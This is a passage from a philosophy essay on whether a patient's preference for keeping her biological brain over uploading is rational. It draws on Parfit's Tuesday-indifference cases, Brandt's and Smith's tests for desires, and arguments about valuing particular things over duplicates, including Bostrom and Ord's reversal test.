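Ana would pass Norman's test in any case. Scarlet's wish for the mud is easy to understand once we learn that it comes from Tara and reminds her of her land, and Ana can tell us at least as much about why she values her brain.

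### Tuesdays and miles

Derek Parfit gave a more precise account of what can be wrong with an end in *Can Desires Be Intrinsically Irrational, or Rationally Required?*, a section of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He thought it irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, such as great pain that one will hate and gain nothing from. But he thought many things could be worth wanting. In his view, a person who loves cold showers isn't irrational, and neither is someone who can't stand squeaking chalk but doesn't mind very similar squeaks. He even praised a whim he took from Thomas Nagel, the wish for parsley on the moon.

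Parfit's clearest examples of irrationality are about how people distribute their concern. One man cares equally about all his future experiences, except the ones he will have on Tuesdays. When a Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but beforehand he would choose a very painful operation on Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. Parfit calls this attitude Future-Tuesday-Indifference and considers it irrational because the fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

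Another of Parfit's examples, the Within-a-Mile Altruist, cares greatly about people who live less than a mile from his home and very little about anyone farther away. He gives generously to flood victims within a mile but won't help those a mile and a quarter away, because he cares much less about their suffering and not because he wants to limit his giving. Parfit considers this pattern of concern irrational because it can't matter so much whether a suffering stranger lives just inside or just outside the line. He doesn't object to caring more about one's own community, and he thinks that someone who cares about nobody but himself may be deplorable without being irrational.

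Both examples rely on the principle that a concern is irrational if it treats cases differently when nothing relevant differs between them. Each man cares less about some suffering because of when or where it happens, although the suffering itself is no different. Parfit calls properties like time and place "purely positional".

Sudden changes in concern are harder to defend than gradual ones. Many people care less about a pain the further off it is. Parfit compares them with an imaginary man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. It is hard to see why a pain should matter half as much because it comes in the fifty-third week instead of the fifty-second.

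If Ana thinks that her brain survives fifty replacements but not the fifty-first, her attitude could have the same flaw. She would avoid it by minding each loss in proportion to the amount of tissue lost. A sudden change in attitude would also be reasonable if something important happened at the fifty-first replacement, for example if the remaining tissue could no longer keep itself alive.

Parfit (2001) later distinguished what we have reason to want, which depends on the facts, from what it is rational for us to want, which depends on our beliefs. If someone falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, though he has no reason to. But Parfit thought that when people know the relevant facts, what they have reason to want and what it is rational for them to want are the same. So if Ana knows everything relevant about brains and uploads, and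 there is no reason to love a brain for its own sake, he would have to call her love irrational.

### Filling in the Tuesday man's psychology

Sharon Street has defended the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays. Richard Chappell summarises her argument in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Street thinks the man seems less irrational when we imagine him in detail, and she distinguishes two ways of doing so.

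In one version, his preferences change at midnight. For six days he arranges to suffer on Tuesday if that will spare him a lesser pain on another day. On Tuesday, he tries to undo those arrangements. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, so our discomfort may come from seeing one person hurt another.

In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, doesn't care about Tuesday's pains even on Tuesday. Perhaps because of some bizarre evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain on that day, like a Buddhist monk who stays calm while hot coals burn him. If Indy hardly suffers from pain on Tuesdays, it makes sense for him to schedule his operations for then.

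Chappell objects that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he would notice one day that he had stopped minding pain and conclude it must be Tuesday. He may therefore care about how pain feels, which happens to vary with the day. To test whether indifference to Tuesday itself is irrational, we have to imagine a man whose mind works the same way all week.

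Chappell then offers Indy a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine will cause the suffering, and if necessary it will convince him on Tuesday that it is Wednesday, so that he can't detach himself from the pain. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, his detachment no longer makes the choice seem reasonable. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays seems as irrational as ever.

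Chappell's man differs slightly from Parfit's, who does care about his pain once Tuesday arrives. But Chappell has isolated the right feature, because Parfit objected to treating the date itself as important. Chappell's conclusion rests on an intuition that most people probably share, but it won't persuade a Humean who doesn't.

Some people who refuse to upload are like Indy. They expect life in a computer to feel colder or less real, so their concern is what their experiences will be like. That defense doesn't work for Ana, who expects her experiences to be the same. To defend her, we need to show that a brain matters in some way that a day of the week doesn't.

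Another criticism of the Tuesday man relies only on his own desires. In Parfit's version, he will want the pain to stop when Tuesday comes, so he will have a reason to avoid it. According to David Sobel, if you will later have a reason to get something, you have a reason now to help bring it about. Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, explains that Street can't make this criticism, because she thinks only present desires provide reasons. Shemmer rejects Sobel's principle too. If a scholar will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live only to make money, Sobel's principle would give him a reason to start working towards that fortune now, though he sees nothing attractive in such a life. Shemmer thinks our future reasons only sometimes count now.

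Even if Sobel is right, Ana has no future self like the one who suffers on Tuesday. If the operation succeeds, she will be glad she chose it, and if it fails, she will have no desires at all. As an upload, she would be glad to be alive, but if she refuses to upload, she will never have that desire, so it can't give her a reason now.

### Whether everyone's ultimate concerns are arbitrary

Hubin replies to Parfit that things are arbitrary only from some point of view. The fact that a pain will be mine and not yours may be morally arbitrary, but it isn't arbitrary if I am looking after my own interests. To prove that the Tuesday man is irrational, Parfit would have to show that the man's indifference is arbitrary from a point of view that reason requires everyone to adopt. We also can't fairly complain that the man can't give a reason for his indifference, because we can't give reasons for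 our own ultimate concerns. If he did give one, such as that Tuesdays are special, he would only show that his indifference depended on some other desire.

Hubin is right that we can't justify every standard by appealing to another, but this is true of standards for belief as well. Imagine someone who expects bread to nourish him on every day except future Tuesdays. We would call him irrational, even though we can't justify relying on past experience without already relying on it somewhere. If we may criticise his exception without a deeper justification, perhaps we may also criticise the exception made by Parfit's man, who doesn't care about his pain on future Tuesdays. Hubin could answer that events can prove only the first man wrong, since bread will nourish him on Tuesdays too. But that answer relies on Hume's assumption that only what can be false can be contrary to reason, which both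 Hubin and Parfit reject.

Hubin also points out that Parfit's complaint about arbitrariness is always about a pattern of concern, never a single desire. The Tuesday man cares about pain but leaves some of it out, and the altruist cares about other people's welfare but leaves most people out. The accountant who fell in love with moths simply began to care about one more thing, without leaving anything out. So Parfit's principle counts against Ana's love for her brain only if that love makes her leave something out of another concern.

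### Brandt's test

Some philosophers have tried to criticise ultimate desires by appealing to the person's own psychology instead of an independent standard of what is worth wanting. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire irrational if the person would lose it after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. She has to consider the available information, which Brandt defines in a passage quoted by Velleman (1988). In Hubin's example, the desire to have children would be irrational if it didn't survive repeated thoughts of dirty nappies, sleepless nights and endless squabbles.

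Brandt used this test to distinguish two standards for actions. An action is rational "to a first approximation" if the person would have done it with her actual desires and the best possible beliefs. It is *fully* rational if she would have done it with the best possible beliefs and with desires that had all passed the test.

Ana's therapy might take several weeks. She would watch films of brain surgery, read about how quickly neurons replace their proteins, picture herself as an upload spending mornings with her daughter, and imagine her funeral if the operation failed. If she still loved her brain as much at the end, her love would be rational by Brandt's standard.

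Ana would be more likely to fail Brandt's test if her attachment to her brain came from an accident of her childhood. In *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper explains that the therapy essentially tries to change peculiar associations that people formed as children and have applied too widely. Suppose that Ana has dreaded machines since she was five, when she spent a night alone in a hospital ward beside one that hummed. If she kept recalling that night and reminding herself that an upload would experience nothing like it, her dread might fade. If her love of her brain faded too, Brandt would call that love irrational. Piper objects that Brandt has only separated psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones.

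Hubin thinks that people can lose desires under this treatment for the wrong reasons. Someone who wants tripe for dinner might lose his appetite if he kept picturing where tripe comes from. A woman might no longer want to spend her life with a man if she knew every thought he had had. But this doesn't give either of them a reason to change their plans, because the first may just be squeamish and the second insecure. Similarly, the films of brain surgery might make Ana stop valuing her brain because she can't stand blood. Ben might lose his wish to continue his thought patterns if he saw a record of everything he has thought since he was ten. Hubin concludes that we need to know whether a desire should survive exposure to the facts, and that Brandt tells us only whether it would.

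Brandt gave two reasons to care about passing his test. Irrational desires are likely to be harmful, and people generally prefer their desires to be rational. He admitted that this wouldn't persuade someone who cared about neither happiness nor inner conflict. Ana's love for her brain could lead to her death, so she has good reason to examine it. But as Hubin says, this reason comes from her other desires. Amelia had a similar reason to stop longing for a healthy relationship with her mother, and it didn't show that anything was wrong with the longing itself.

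### Smith's test

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith counted it against a desire if it fitted badly with a person's other desires. On his account, a person can ask whether some more general desire would justify and explain her specific ones. If so, adding it may make her set of desires better justified, and she can then question any desire that doesn't fit. Hills, in *Why Prefer a System of Desires*, quotes Smith's explanation that in doing this she is trying to decide whether what she wants is desirable for its own sake.

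This test can reveal a fault in the Tuesday man's desires by comparing them only with each other. A general desire to avoid pain would explain why he wants to avoid future pain on every other day, but his indifference to pain on future Tuesdays doesn't fit. *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007), an earlier post on Chappell's blog, similarly says that he fails to treat like cases alike and that a more coherent set of desires would include pleasure on future Tuesdays. But he would be equally consistent if he stopped caring about future pain altogether. Smith could reply that the man would then have to give up many more of his desires, which is true, but it doesn't explain why pain is worth avoiding.

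Whatever support Ana's love for her brain has from her other values, she could also fail Smith's test because of which parts of her brain she loves. Suppose she would refuse $1 million to let surgeons replace the right half with silicon but would let them replace the left half in exchange for a holiday, even though she knows of no difference between the halves that she cares about. A general desire to keep her living brain would explain why she protects the right half, but it conflicts with her indifference to the left. She could pass the test by caring more about the left half or less about the right. If she instead cares about the whole brain, she has nothing to correct.

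Smith has since given up this account. In *Rethinking The Moral Problem* (2024), he says that his earlier book was wrong about what makes ultimate desires open to criticism, and that the nature of agency offers a more promising answer. Perhaps every agent must have certain desires to be an agent at all. But as with Korsgaard's argument, a critic would still have to show that those desires rule out Ana's.

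### Whether neurons are like Tuesdays

Broome argued that only some differences between outcomes can rationally matter, and Parfit's examples suggest that a difference in time or place alone isn't one of them. A critic might add that being made of neurons isn't one either. Ana's life as an upload would include the same conversations, worries and mornings with her daughter, and they would feel the same. If we ask why she would rather have them in her brain, she can only answer, "Because it's my brain," which may seem no better a reason than "Because it's a Tuesday." She has never seen her brain, and she would never have noticed if surgeons had secretly replaced it ten years ago.

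The fact that someone wouldn't notice a difference doesn't prove much about whether it is irrational to care about it. People want their spouses to be faithful as well as to seem faithful, and this isn't foolish just because they wouldn't notice a well-hidden affair.

Whether Ana resembles the Tuesday man depends on whether she cares less about her own experiences when they occur in silicon. We can't tell from her earlier figure of 40 per cent. She may give everything that happens to her as an upload only 40 per cent of its normal importance, or she may care about her experiences equally in either form and also value her brain for its own sake.

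A choice about pain would distinguish these attitudes. Suppose Ana will upload tonight whatever she does, so she cannot save her brain. The clinic has to run a test that will give her a headache, which will last one hour if the test comes before the scan and two hours, feeling just as bad, if it comes afterwards. If Ana discounts what she feels as an upload, she will count the two hours as 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of an hour and choose the longer headache. Parfit could then criticise her as he criticises the man who would rather suffer for three weeks next year than for two weeks this year. But if she chooses the shorter headache, as most people who love their brains surely would, she cares about her pain in the same way whether she feels it in her brain or as an upload. Her love for her brain is then an additional concern, like the accountant's love of moths, and she does not draw a line between her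 pains as the Tuesday man does.

Ana's brain also differs from a Tuesday in ways that could matter. A day is a Tuesday only by convention, and if governments renamed the days of the week, the man would have to decide whether to move his indifference. Renaming silicon wouldn't turn it into neurons. More importantly, Ana's brain has a causal and historical tie to her life. It has produced all her thoughts, it stores her memories, and an injury to it could have changed her character. Tuesdays have no such tie to the man's life that Wednesdays lack. People commonly cite a thing's history as a reason to keep an old house or a wedding ring, while nobody gives reasons like the Tuesday man's, though whether history is a good reason to value something is a further question.

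Someone who wants living neurons, but doesn't mind whose they are, can't appeal to a shared history. But she isn't relying on mere position either, because neurons and silicon chips are different kinds of thing. If a critic asks what is good about neurons, she may only be able to say that she likes being made of living matter. That is enough if living matter is in any respect worth wanting, and someone as tolerant of whims as Parfit would find it hard to rule that out.

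Ana's history with her brain may give her a reason to want it to survive, but not to care less about what she would feel as an upload. Similarly, a man whose wife died on a Tuesday may have a reason to treat Tuesdays as special, but not to think that pain on a Tuesday matters less.

It also doesn't show how much Ana should care about her brain. Putting parsley on the moon may be an excellent whim, but if a man risked his life to do it, his friends would think he had lost his sense of proportion. Ana would choose an operation with a 55 per cent chance of killing her over an upload that is certain to work. Her friends might agree that a brain is worth something but deny that it is worth that risk. This objection is fairer than the comparison with Tuesdays, but Parfit's principle doesn't support it, because the principle concerns where a person draws distinctions, not how strongly she feels.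 To make the objection convincing, her friends would need to explain how much a living brain is worth and why.

### Equal moral status

There is also a moral objection to caring about neurons. In *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, Bostrom (2001) wrote that "carbon-chauvinism" is objectionable on the same grounds as racism. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in a 2014 handbook chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, where they call it the Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination. It implies that a being made of silicon and a being made of living tissue have equal moral status if they function in the same way and have the same experiences.

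Something has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, as a person does and a rock does not. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that a being's substrate, the material it is made of, lacks fundamental moral significance for the same reason that skin colour does. They don't claim that a digital computer could be conscious, and they allow that substrate would matter if it affected consciousness or functionality. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* similarly proposes that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant to moral status.

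Ana can accept all of this. She can believe that torturing a conscious upload would be as wrong as torturing her, and vote for a law that gives uploads the same rights as everyone else. But it doesn't follow that she has to become an upload herself. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's principle is about how much an upload would count morally, and she is deciding what she wants to happen to her own brain.

Their comparison with skin colour actually supports her position. Skin colour doesn't affect anyone's moral status, but a black woman who refuses a harmless treatment that would turn her skin white is neither racist nor irrational. She may love her colour because it is hers, or because she shares it with her parents.

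Bostrom and Yudkowsky also defend a companion principle, that how a being came into existence makes no difference to its moral status. But they add that parents have special duties to their own child, which they wouldn't have to another child exactly like it. So a person can have reason to treat two beings differently even when they have the same moral status. A duty to a child is very different from love for an organ, but if equal status doesn't require parents to treat two identical children alike, it can hardly require Ana to be indifferent between her brain and a computer.

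The principle would count against Ana if she wanted to keep her brain only because she saw uploads as second-class people and dreaded becoming one. If uploading left her consciousness and abilities unchanged, the principle implies that she would matter just as much morally as before, so her reason for refusing would be mistaken. Her friends could check for this attitude by asking how she would treat her sister if her sister uploaded. If Ana would stop confiding in her, or wouldn't trust her to look after the child, they should suspect prejudice. If Ana would treat her sister the same as always but still refuse to upload, they would need another explanation of what is wrong with loving her own brain.

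## Caring about a particular thing and not its duplicate

Ana keeps a drawing that her daughter made at the age of three, though it isn't very good. If someone spilled coffee on it and secretly replaced it with an exact copy, Ana would feel cheated when she found out, and few people would call her irrational. She can say that she feels the same way about her brain. On this defence, people can reasonably love a particular thing, and a perfect duplicate of it is still a different thing.

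### Exchanging a friend for her duplicate

In *Irreplaceability and Unique Value*, Grau imagines that a close friend of yours is moving to a planet exactly like Earth, where her life will go as well as it would have gone here. You will never hear from her again, but an exact duplicate, created just before she leaves, will take over her job and her friendships. Grau expects most people to feel that they would still lose something valuable. Anyone who doubts this can imagine the roles reversed. If you were the one leaving, and your friend didn't mind once she heard that a duplicate of you was coming, you might wonder whether she had ever loved you.

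If you would miss your friend even though the duplicate has all of her qualities, you didn't love only her qualities. Pascal thought that we never love anything else in a person. His example was a man who loves a woman for her beauty and stops loving her when smallpox destroys it, though she survives. Your love also doesn't depend on believing that nobody could copy your friend. Harry Frankfurt imagined meeting an exact duplicate of his daughter, and was sure he wouldn't conclude that he had been wrong to love his daughter as he did. Ana can likewise accept that a scan would capture everything about how her brain works.

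It is harder to say why anyone should love like this. Reasons seem to be general. If you love your friend because she is funny and kind, you have the same reason to love anyone equally funny and kind, including her duplicate. Grau answers that two people who love each other share a history that nobody else can have. The duplicate remembers sitting up with you one night in a hospital corridor, although it was your friend who was there.

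G. E. Moore held that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on what the thing is like in itself, so exact duplicates must have the same intrinsic value. The value that makes your friend irreplaceable must therefore come from her relations to other things, such as what she has done with you. Value of this kind can still be terminal. Ana's drawing matters to her because of who made it, but she doesn't want it as a means to anything. Grau thinks such an attachment is partly nonrational, because reasons don't fully explain it, but not irrational. If he is right, Ana's attachment to the drawing need not be irrational.

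This defence doesn't cover everyone who would refuse a duplicate. One Jimi Hendrix fan might refuse a perfect new copy of a guitar Hendrix owned, yet happily exchange the original for another of Hendrix's guitars. A second fan might want only the guitar Hendrix played at Woodstock, and Ana resembles this fan. A patient who wants living neurons but doesn't mind whose they are resembles the first fan, since another living brain would suit her just as well.

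### Cohen on keeping what already exists

In ordinary life people also resist replacing old things with better ones. In *Rescuing conservatism*, G. A. Cohen (2011) defends this bias towards keeping valuable things and distinguishes two attitudes behind it. We can value something as the particular valuable thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. A tourist might want a village to keep its medieval chapel even if an architect could build a finer one. A man might want to keep an ugly chapel because he was married there.

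In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) illustrates the general idea with the Book of Job. God lets Satan destroy Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job can love them and still have reason to regret what happened, because they don't make up for the children who died. Nebel adds that the reason to keep what exists is not absolute, and that people who accept it can disagree about how strong it is.

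A living brain could fit Cohen's first category. It is intricate and took decades to form, and someone might think destroying it is a loss even if a computer then does all its work. But if Ana values her brain for these reasons, she should feel much the same about other people's brains. Suppose a stranger has uploaded by the method that leaves the brain alive but unconscious, and the hospital wants to stop maintaining it. If Ana has no objection, but would pay to keep her own brain alive in the same circumstances, she values hers because of its connection to her.

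I suspect most people who love their bodies are like this.

Someone can be glad to have her grandmother's hands without thinking that everyone should admire them. Likewise, Ana can value her brain without claiming that it is precious in itself, just as she can value her daughter's drawing without claiming that it belongs in a museum. This makes her position easier to defend, but it also means that her reason may matter little to anyone else.

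Cohen briefly considers a third idea, that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to control everything. This doesn't help Ana much. She didn't choose her brain, but she didn't choose her disease either, and she wants surgeons to remove the disease.

Keeping things can mean giving up better ones. *Question of Conservatism* (2008), a post on Chappell's blog, quotes Cohen's admission that conservatives "sacrifice value in order not to sacrifice things that have value". The post objects that Cohen has turned a bias into a principle. We wouldn't want to exchange the people we love for strangers with whom we'd have even better relationships, but perhaps this shows only that love distorts our preferences in ways that are fortunate but not strictly rational.

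That criticism assumes that strictly rational preferences follow the amount of value in each outcome, which Cohen denies. By this standard, a father who would exchange his son for a slightly happier boy is more rational than other fathers. Some people will accept that conclusion, and others will take it as a reason to doubt the standard. Either way, if Ana is irrational only in the sense that every loving parent is, her friends have identified at most a minor fault.

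### Experiments with duplicates

The preference for originals appears early in life. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates*, Hood and Bloom (2008) showed children of about four and a half a scientific-looking machine that seemed to copy any object. It was a conjuror's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen put the replicas inside. The children were less likely to accept a copy of an attachment object, such as the blanket or soft toy they took to bed every night, than a copy of a favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy their attachment object at all, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

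A second study tested children aged six or seven on average. Many valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but the children showed no such preference for the original of another kind of valuable object. So even young children's preferences depend on more than what they can see and touch.

Adults pay high prices for things that famous people have owned. In *Celebrity Contagion and the Value of Objects*, Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom (2011) compared three explanations: buyers might enjoy the association with the celebrity, expect to resell the object, or believe that it contains some remnant of its owner, which psychologists call contagion. Resale mattered somewhat, but contagion seemed to be the critical factor. In one experiment, described in Science News' *Bieber fever and other contagions reveal some things about fame*, students considered buying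 a sweater. The more physical contact an admired celebrity had had with it, the more desirable they found it. If the owner was someone like Saddam Hussein, the less he had touched it, the more willing they were to buy it.

Real auctions show a similar pattern. Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity* reports that objects sold for more, relative to the auction houses' estimates, when people thought the owner had more contact with them. The belongings of the fraudster Bernie Madoff showed a slight trend in the opposite direction. Contact made no difference for objects that sold for over $10,000, most of which were jewellery.

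These findings show what people value, but a common preference can still be irrational. The celebrity studies might even count against Ana's preference. If buyers want a celebrity's sweater because they think something of its owner has soaked into the wool, their preference depends on a doubtful belief, and hers might too.

In one way her case is stronger than the buyers', because her brain does carry traces of her life. Learning to swim and bringing up a child changed the connections between her neurons. But the scan would record those connections, so if she values the traces for what they store, uploading would preserve what she values. If she thinks her cells also contain some essence of her that no scan could detect, she needs evidence for it. She avoids both problems if she wants the original traces for themselves, as she wants the original drawing.

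### From a friend to a brain

Exchanging a friend for a duplicate is troubling because your friend goes away. But Ana is sure that the upload would be her. If she is right, nobody goes away when she uploads, and her daughter still has the mother who taught her to walk and their shared history. So our reluctance to exchange people doesn't directly support Ana's refusal. It might even count against it, because the operation could take an irreplaceable person from her daughter, whereas uploading would save that person.

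*Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, by Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom, suggests that children, too, think a mind is harder to duplicate than a body. Five- and six-year-olds saw a live hamster that a machine had apparently copied. They thought the second hamster had more of the first one's physical properties than of its memories. If adults have similar intuitions, those who say that nobody could replace a person they love may be thinking more of her mind and her past than of her body.

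Ana could reply that loving a person includes loving their body. A widower misses his wife's hands and the smell of her hair. But if she had come home from hospital with an artificial hip, he wouldn't have mourned the old one. People sometimes love a part of a person's body for its own sake, but they can also keep loving the person as the parts change.

The drawing is a better comparison, because a person can lose either a drawing or a brain and survive. Someone may cherish an organ without ever having seen it. A man whose doctors replace the pacemaker that has kept him alive for twenty years may want to take the old one home and keep it, even though he never saw it while it was working. Ana may feel the same way about her brain, which has done far more for her than any pacemaker could.

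But this comparison doesn't answer the complaint from Ana's friends that she would be taking too large a risk. A mother's friends would understand if she ran into a burning house for her daughter, but they would be alarmed if she ran in for her daughter's drawing. Our attitude to people might justify a risk as large as Ana's, but Ana believes the person is safe either way.

She can answer that her brain matters to her more than any heirloom, because it is a link to her past and also makes her a living creature now, which she wants to remain. That may well explain why she would risk so much. But then she is no longer relying only on the brain being irreplaceable, and she also has to explain why being biologically alive matters so much.

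### The upload as another particular

If Ana uploads, the upload will soon be more than a duplicate. Within a year it will have helped her daughter learn to read, quarrelled with her sister and made friends of its own. She will also have a history with the machine that runs her. If someone offers to destroy that machine and run her mind on a better one, she might refuse for the same reason she now gives for keeping her brain.

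So the case for keeping particular things gives people a reason to keep whatever they have lived in, whether that is a brain or a computer. If Ana had spent forty years as an upload, the same argument would give her a reason to stay one, so it doesn't favour biology as such.

She may still lose something by changing now. A married woman may know that if her husband died, she would eventually love a second husband and find him just as irreplaceable. She still cares which of them she is married to, and her first husband's death would be a loss even though she would expect to get over it.

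### The reversal test

All this may sound like a clever excuse for preferring what one is used to, and psychologists have plenty of evidence that people have this preference. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an experiment in which researchers gave one group of students decorated mugs and another group large chocolate bars. When offered an exchange, about 90 per cent of the students kept what they had, although chance had determined who got which.

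In another study, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of those who already had very reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Of the customers with the less reliable service, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable one. The students might have grown fond of their mugs, and Bostrom and Ord allow that such fondness needn't be irrational, but fondness is less likely to explain why customers kept a service with more power cuts.

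Bostrom and Ord propose a test for detecting an irrational bias of this kind. They ask anyone who thinks that increasing some quantity would make things worse whether decreasing it would also make things worse. Someone who says yes should explain why the present amount is better than slightly more or slightly less. For most quantities, few of the possible values are better than those just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of those few. Their main example is intelligence. People who oppose raising it would seldom agree to lower it.

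The test applies to Ana after the company has replaced ten per cent of her brain. Suppose it offers to replace another ten per cent, or to put living neurons back where the implants are. Both procedures are free and safe, and she refuses both. Her friends can ask what is so good about a brain that is 90 per cent biological. She might say that she hates operations, or that she has grown attached to the implants as well. If she has no answer, they have reason to suspect that she just dislikes change.

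Her original choice doesn't fit the test so well. An entirely biological brain can't become more biological, and when there are only two options, it wouldn't be surprising if she already had the better one. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise. But we can still reverse Ana's starting point. If she had always been an upload, would she pay a clinic to move her into a living brain, with the same experiences and the same number of years to live?

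If she would want to be biological even if she weren't already, her preference is more than a liking for the status quo. If she wouldn't, her friends may say that she defends neurons only because she happens to have them.

Bostrom and Ord's second test is for people who say that change is too disruptive or risky. Suppose a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and doctors use a permanent enhancement to make up for it. Years later the poison disappears, and people are about to become more intelligent than ever. Almost nobody would want to poison the water again to prevent this, so it is hard to see why the enhancement would have been bad without the poison.

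We could try this on Ana by supposing that a toxin has killed some of her neurons and doctors have replaced them with implants. Once the toxin is gone, the doctors offer to grow new neurons, and she decides to keep the implants. This doesn't show that she should have welcomed implants while her neurons were healthy, because the new neurons would not be the ones she lost, whereas a level of intelligence is the same however people reach it.

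### Nebel's reply

Nebel grants that Cohen's view supports a bias towards the status quo, and argues that the bias is sometimes rational. If we have reason to keep existing valuable things, someone who opposes change in either direction may have a good explanation, because either change would destroy something valuable. Ana would have a reason to keep her brain, and if she had always been an upload, she would have had a reason to remain one.

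Her preference would then depend on where she starts. Write B for life in her brain and U for life as an upload, and let a subscript show which she has now. Her preferences are:

- U ≺_B B
- B ≺_U U

Her two preferences would contradict each other if she held both at once, but she holds only one at a time. The company can't use them to pump money out of her either, because she never pays to leave the state she is in, and the company would have to pay her for every move.

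Nebel doesn't try to prove that Cohen is right. The reply works only if what Ana wants to keep is valuable. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move Britain's traffic to the right-hand side of the road with no accidents, confusion or expense. There is nothing valuable about the left-hand side itself, so many people think Parliament would then have no reason to prefer it, even though people have driven on the left for so long.

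Coca-Cola is a more awkward example, given how the LessWrong commenter defended people who refuse to upload. In 1985 the company replaced its original formula with one that had done much better in blind tastings, and customers were so angry that it brought the old drink back. Nebel doubts that Cohen's principle supports the customers, because a soft drink isn't valuable for its own sake, though he allows that some people might see the original as part of their culture. Ana's friends will say that a brain, like a soft drink, is good only for what it does, while she will say it is more like the drawing, and the reversal test can't settle which of them is right.

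The charge of bias is even harder to defend for someone who agrees with Hume that reasons come only from what people want. Nebel argues that this view offers no good way to condemn a preference for the status quo. Ana might know all the facts and still have this preference, and calling it arbitrary is no more effective than it was against the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays.

### What the test can still find

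The reversal test can show that Ana has misdescribed what she values. If she says that she wants to be made of living matter, but admits that she would have been content to remain an upload, living matter isn't what she cares about most. She may love this particular brain, or she may prefer whatever state she is in. The reversal test doesn't distinguish these attitudes, but we can do so by asking whether she would pay to go back if she had just uploaded and the clinic had kept her old brain alive.

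| What she cares about | Would pay to return to her old brain | Would pay for a living brain if she had always been an upload |
|---|---|---|
| This particular brain | Yes | No |
| Being made of living matter | Yes | Yes |
| Staying as she is | No | No |

After the company had replaced all of Ana's neurons with silicon, she paid $50,000 to get them back. Someone who merely disliked change would have kept the silicon. Ana may be irrational in some other way, but she doesn't seem to be acting on a simple preference for the status quo.

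She may still give her attachment too much weight. Nebel warns that people can use Cohen's principle to rationalise a bias that goes well beyond it. People tend to give losses more weight than gains, and a change of wording can make the same outcome seem like either. Bostrom and Ord cite work by B. J. McNeil and colleagues, who found that both doctors' and patients' preferences between surgery and radiation for lung cancer varied markedly depending on whether they heard the likely results in terms of deaths or survivals.

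Ana chose her figure of 40 per cent while thinking of uploading as losing her brain. Her doctor could ask her again, reminding her that she will die without treatment and describing each option by the years of life it might give her. If she then says 70 per cent, she has no settled view of how much her brain is worth to her, and she should find out why her answer changed before she lets anyone operate.

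## Whether valuing one's thought patterns is on firmer ground

Ben wants his thought patterns to continue, which could be a different wish from wanting to stay alive. His friends treat the two as the same, and wanting to stay alive seems to need no defence, so they never ask him to defend what he values. In ordinary life a person keeps his thought patterns for as long as he lives, so he never has to choose between these wishes, but philosophers have invented cases in which he does.

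### One person becomes two

In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit notes that some people lose the use of half their brain and change little mentally. He supposes that either half of his own brain could support his whole mental life. In what he calls the Single Case, surgeons destroy one half and transplant the other into a body just like his. He thinks he would survive, since he could survive both with half a brain and after a brain transplant. In the Double Case, surgeons transplant each half into a different body, and two people wake up who are both just like him.

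They can't both be Parfit, because they are two different people, and nothing makes one of them Parfit rather than the other. So it seems that neither is. But his relation to each of them is the same as his relation to the one survivor in the Single Case. If that relation contained everything worth caring about in the Single Case, it must still do so when somebody else wakes up in another room. Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is that at least one future person will be psychologically continuous with him, or have enough of his brain, or both, whether or not that person is identical to him.

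He compares this with a community where every child is a twin, and a child who loses its twin suffers psychological damage. Parents there think it vital for a child to have a twin. When some of them have triplets, those children strictly speaking have no twin, but it would be silly to despair, because what mattered was having a sibling.

Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, applies the argument to uploading. Suppose psychological continuity makes an upload the same person as the original, as long as there is only one upload. Ben then survives if technicians load his patterns onto one computer, but not if they load them onto two. If survival is what he cares about, he should welcome the first computer and dread the second, which seems absurd.

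But this argument doesn't show that Ben values the right thing. In the Double Case each survivor has half of a living brain, so Ana could accept everything Parfit says about it and be glad that both halves of her brain are still alive. The case shows that what matters can link one person to two, but not whether that link is the pattern, the tissue or both. When a critic complained that the argument assumed the importance of psychological continuity, Parfit (1993) replied that he hadn't even mentioned it when he gave the argument.

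David Lewis hoped to show that identity and psychological continuity both matter. On his theory, if Ben is going to divide, two people have shared his body all along, and both survive. Parfit, in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, denied that this could work. In Weir's version of the objection, someone destroys the second computer soon after both uploads wake. One of the two people who shared Ben's earlier life is gone, yet somebody psychologically continuous with him is still running on the first computer. So a wish to survive still differs from a wish for continuity, and Lewis conceded the point.

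### Parfit and Johnston on lower-level facts

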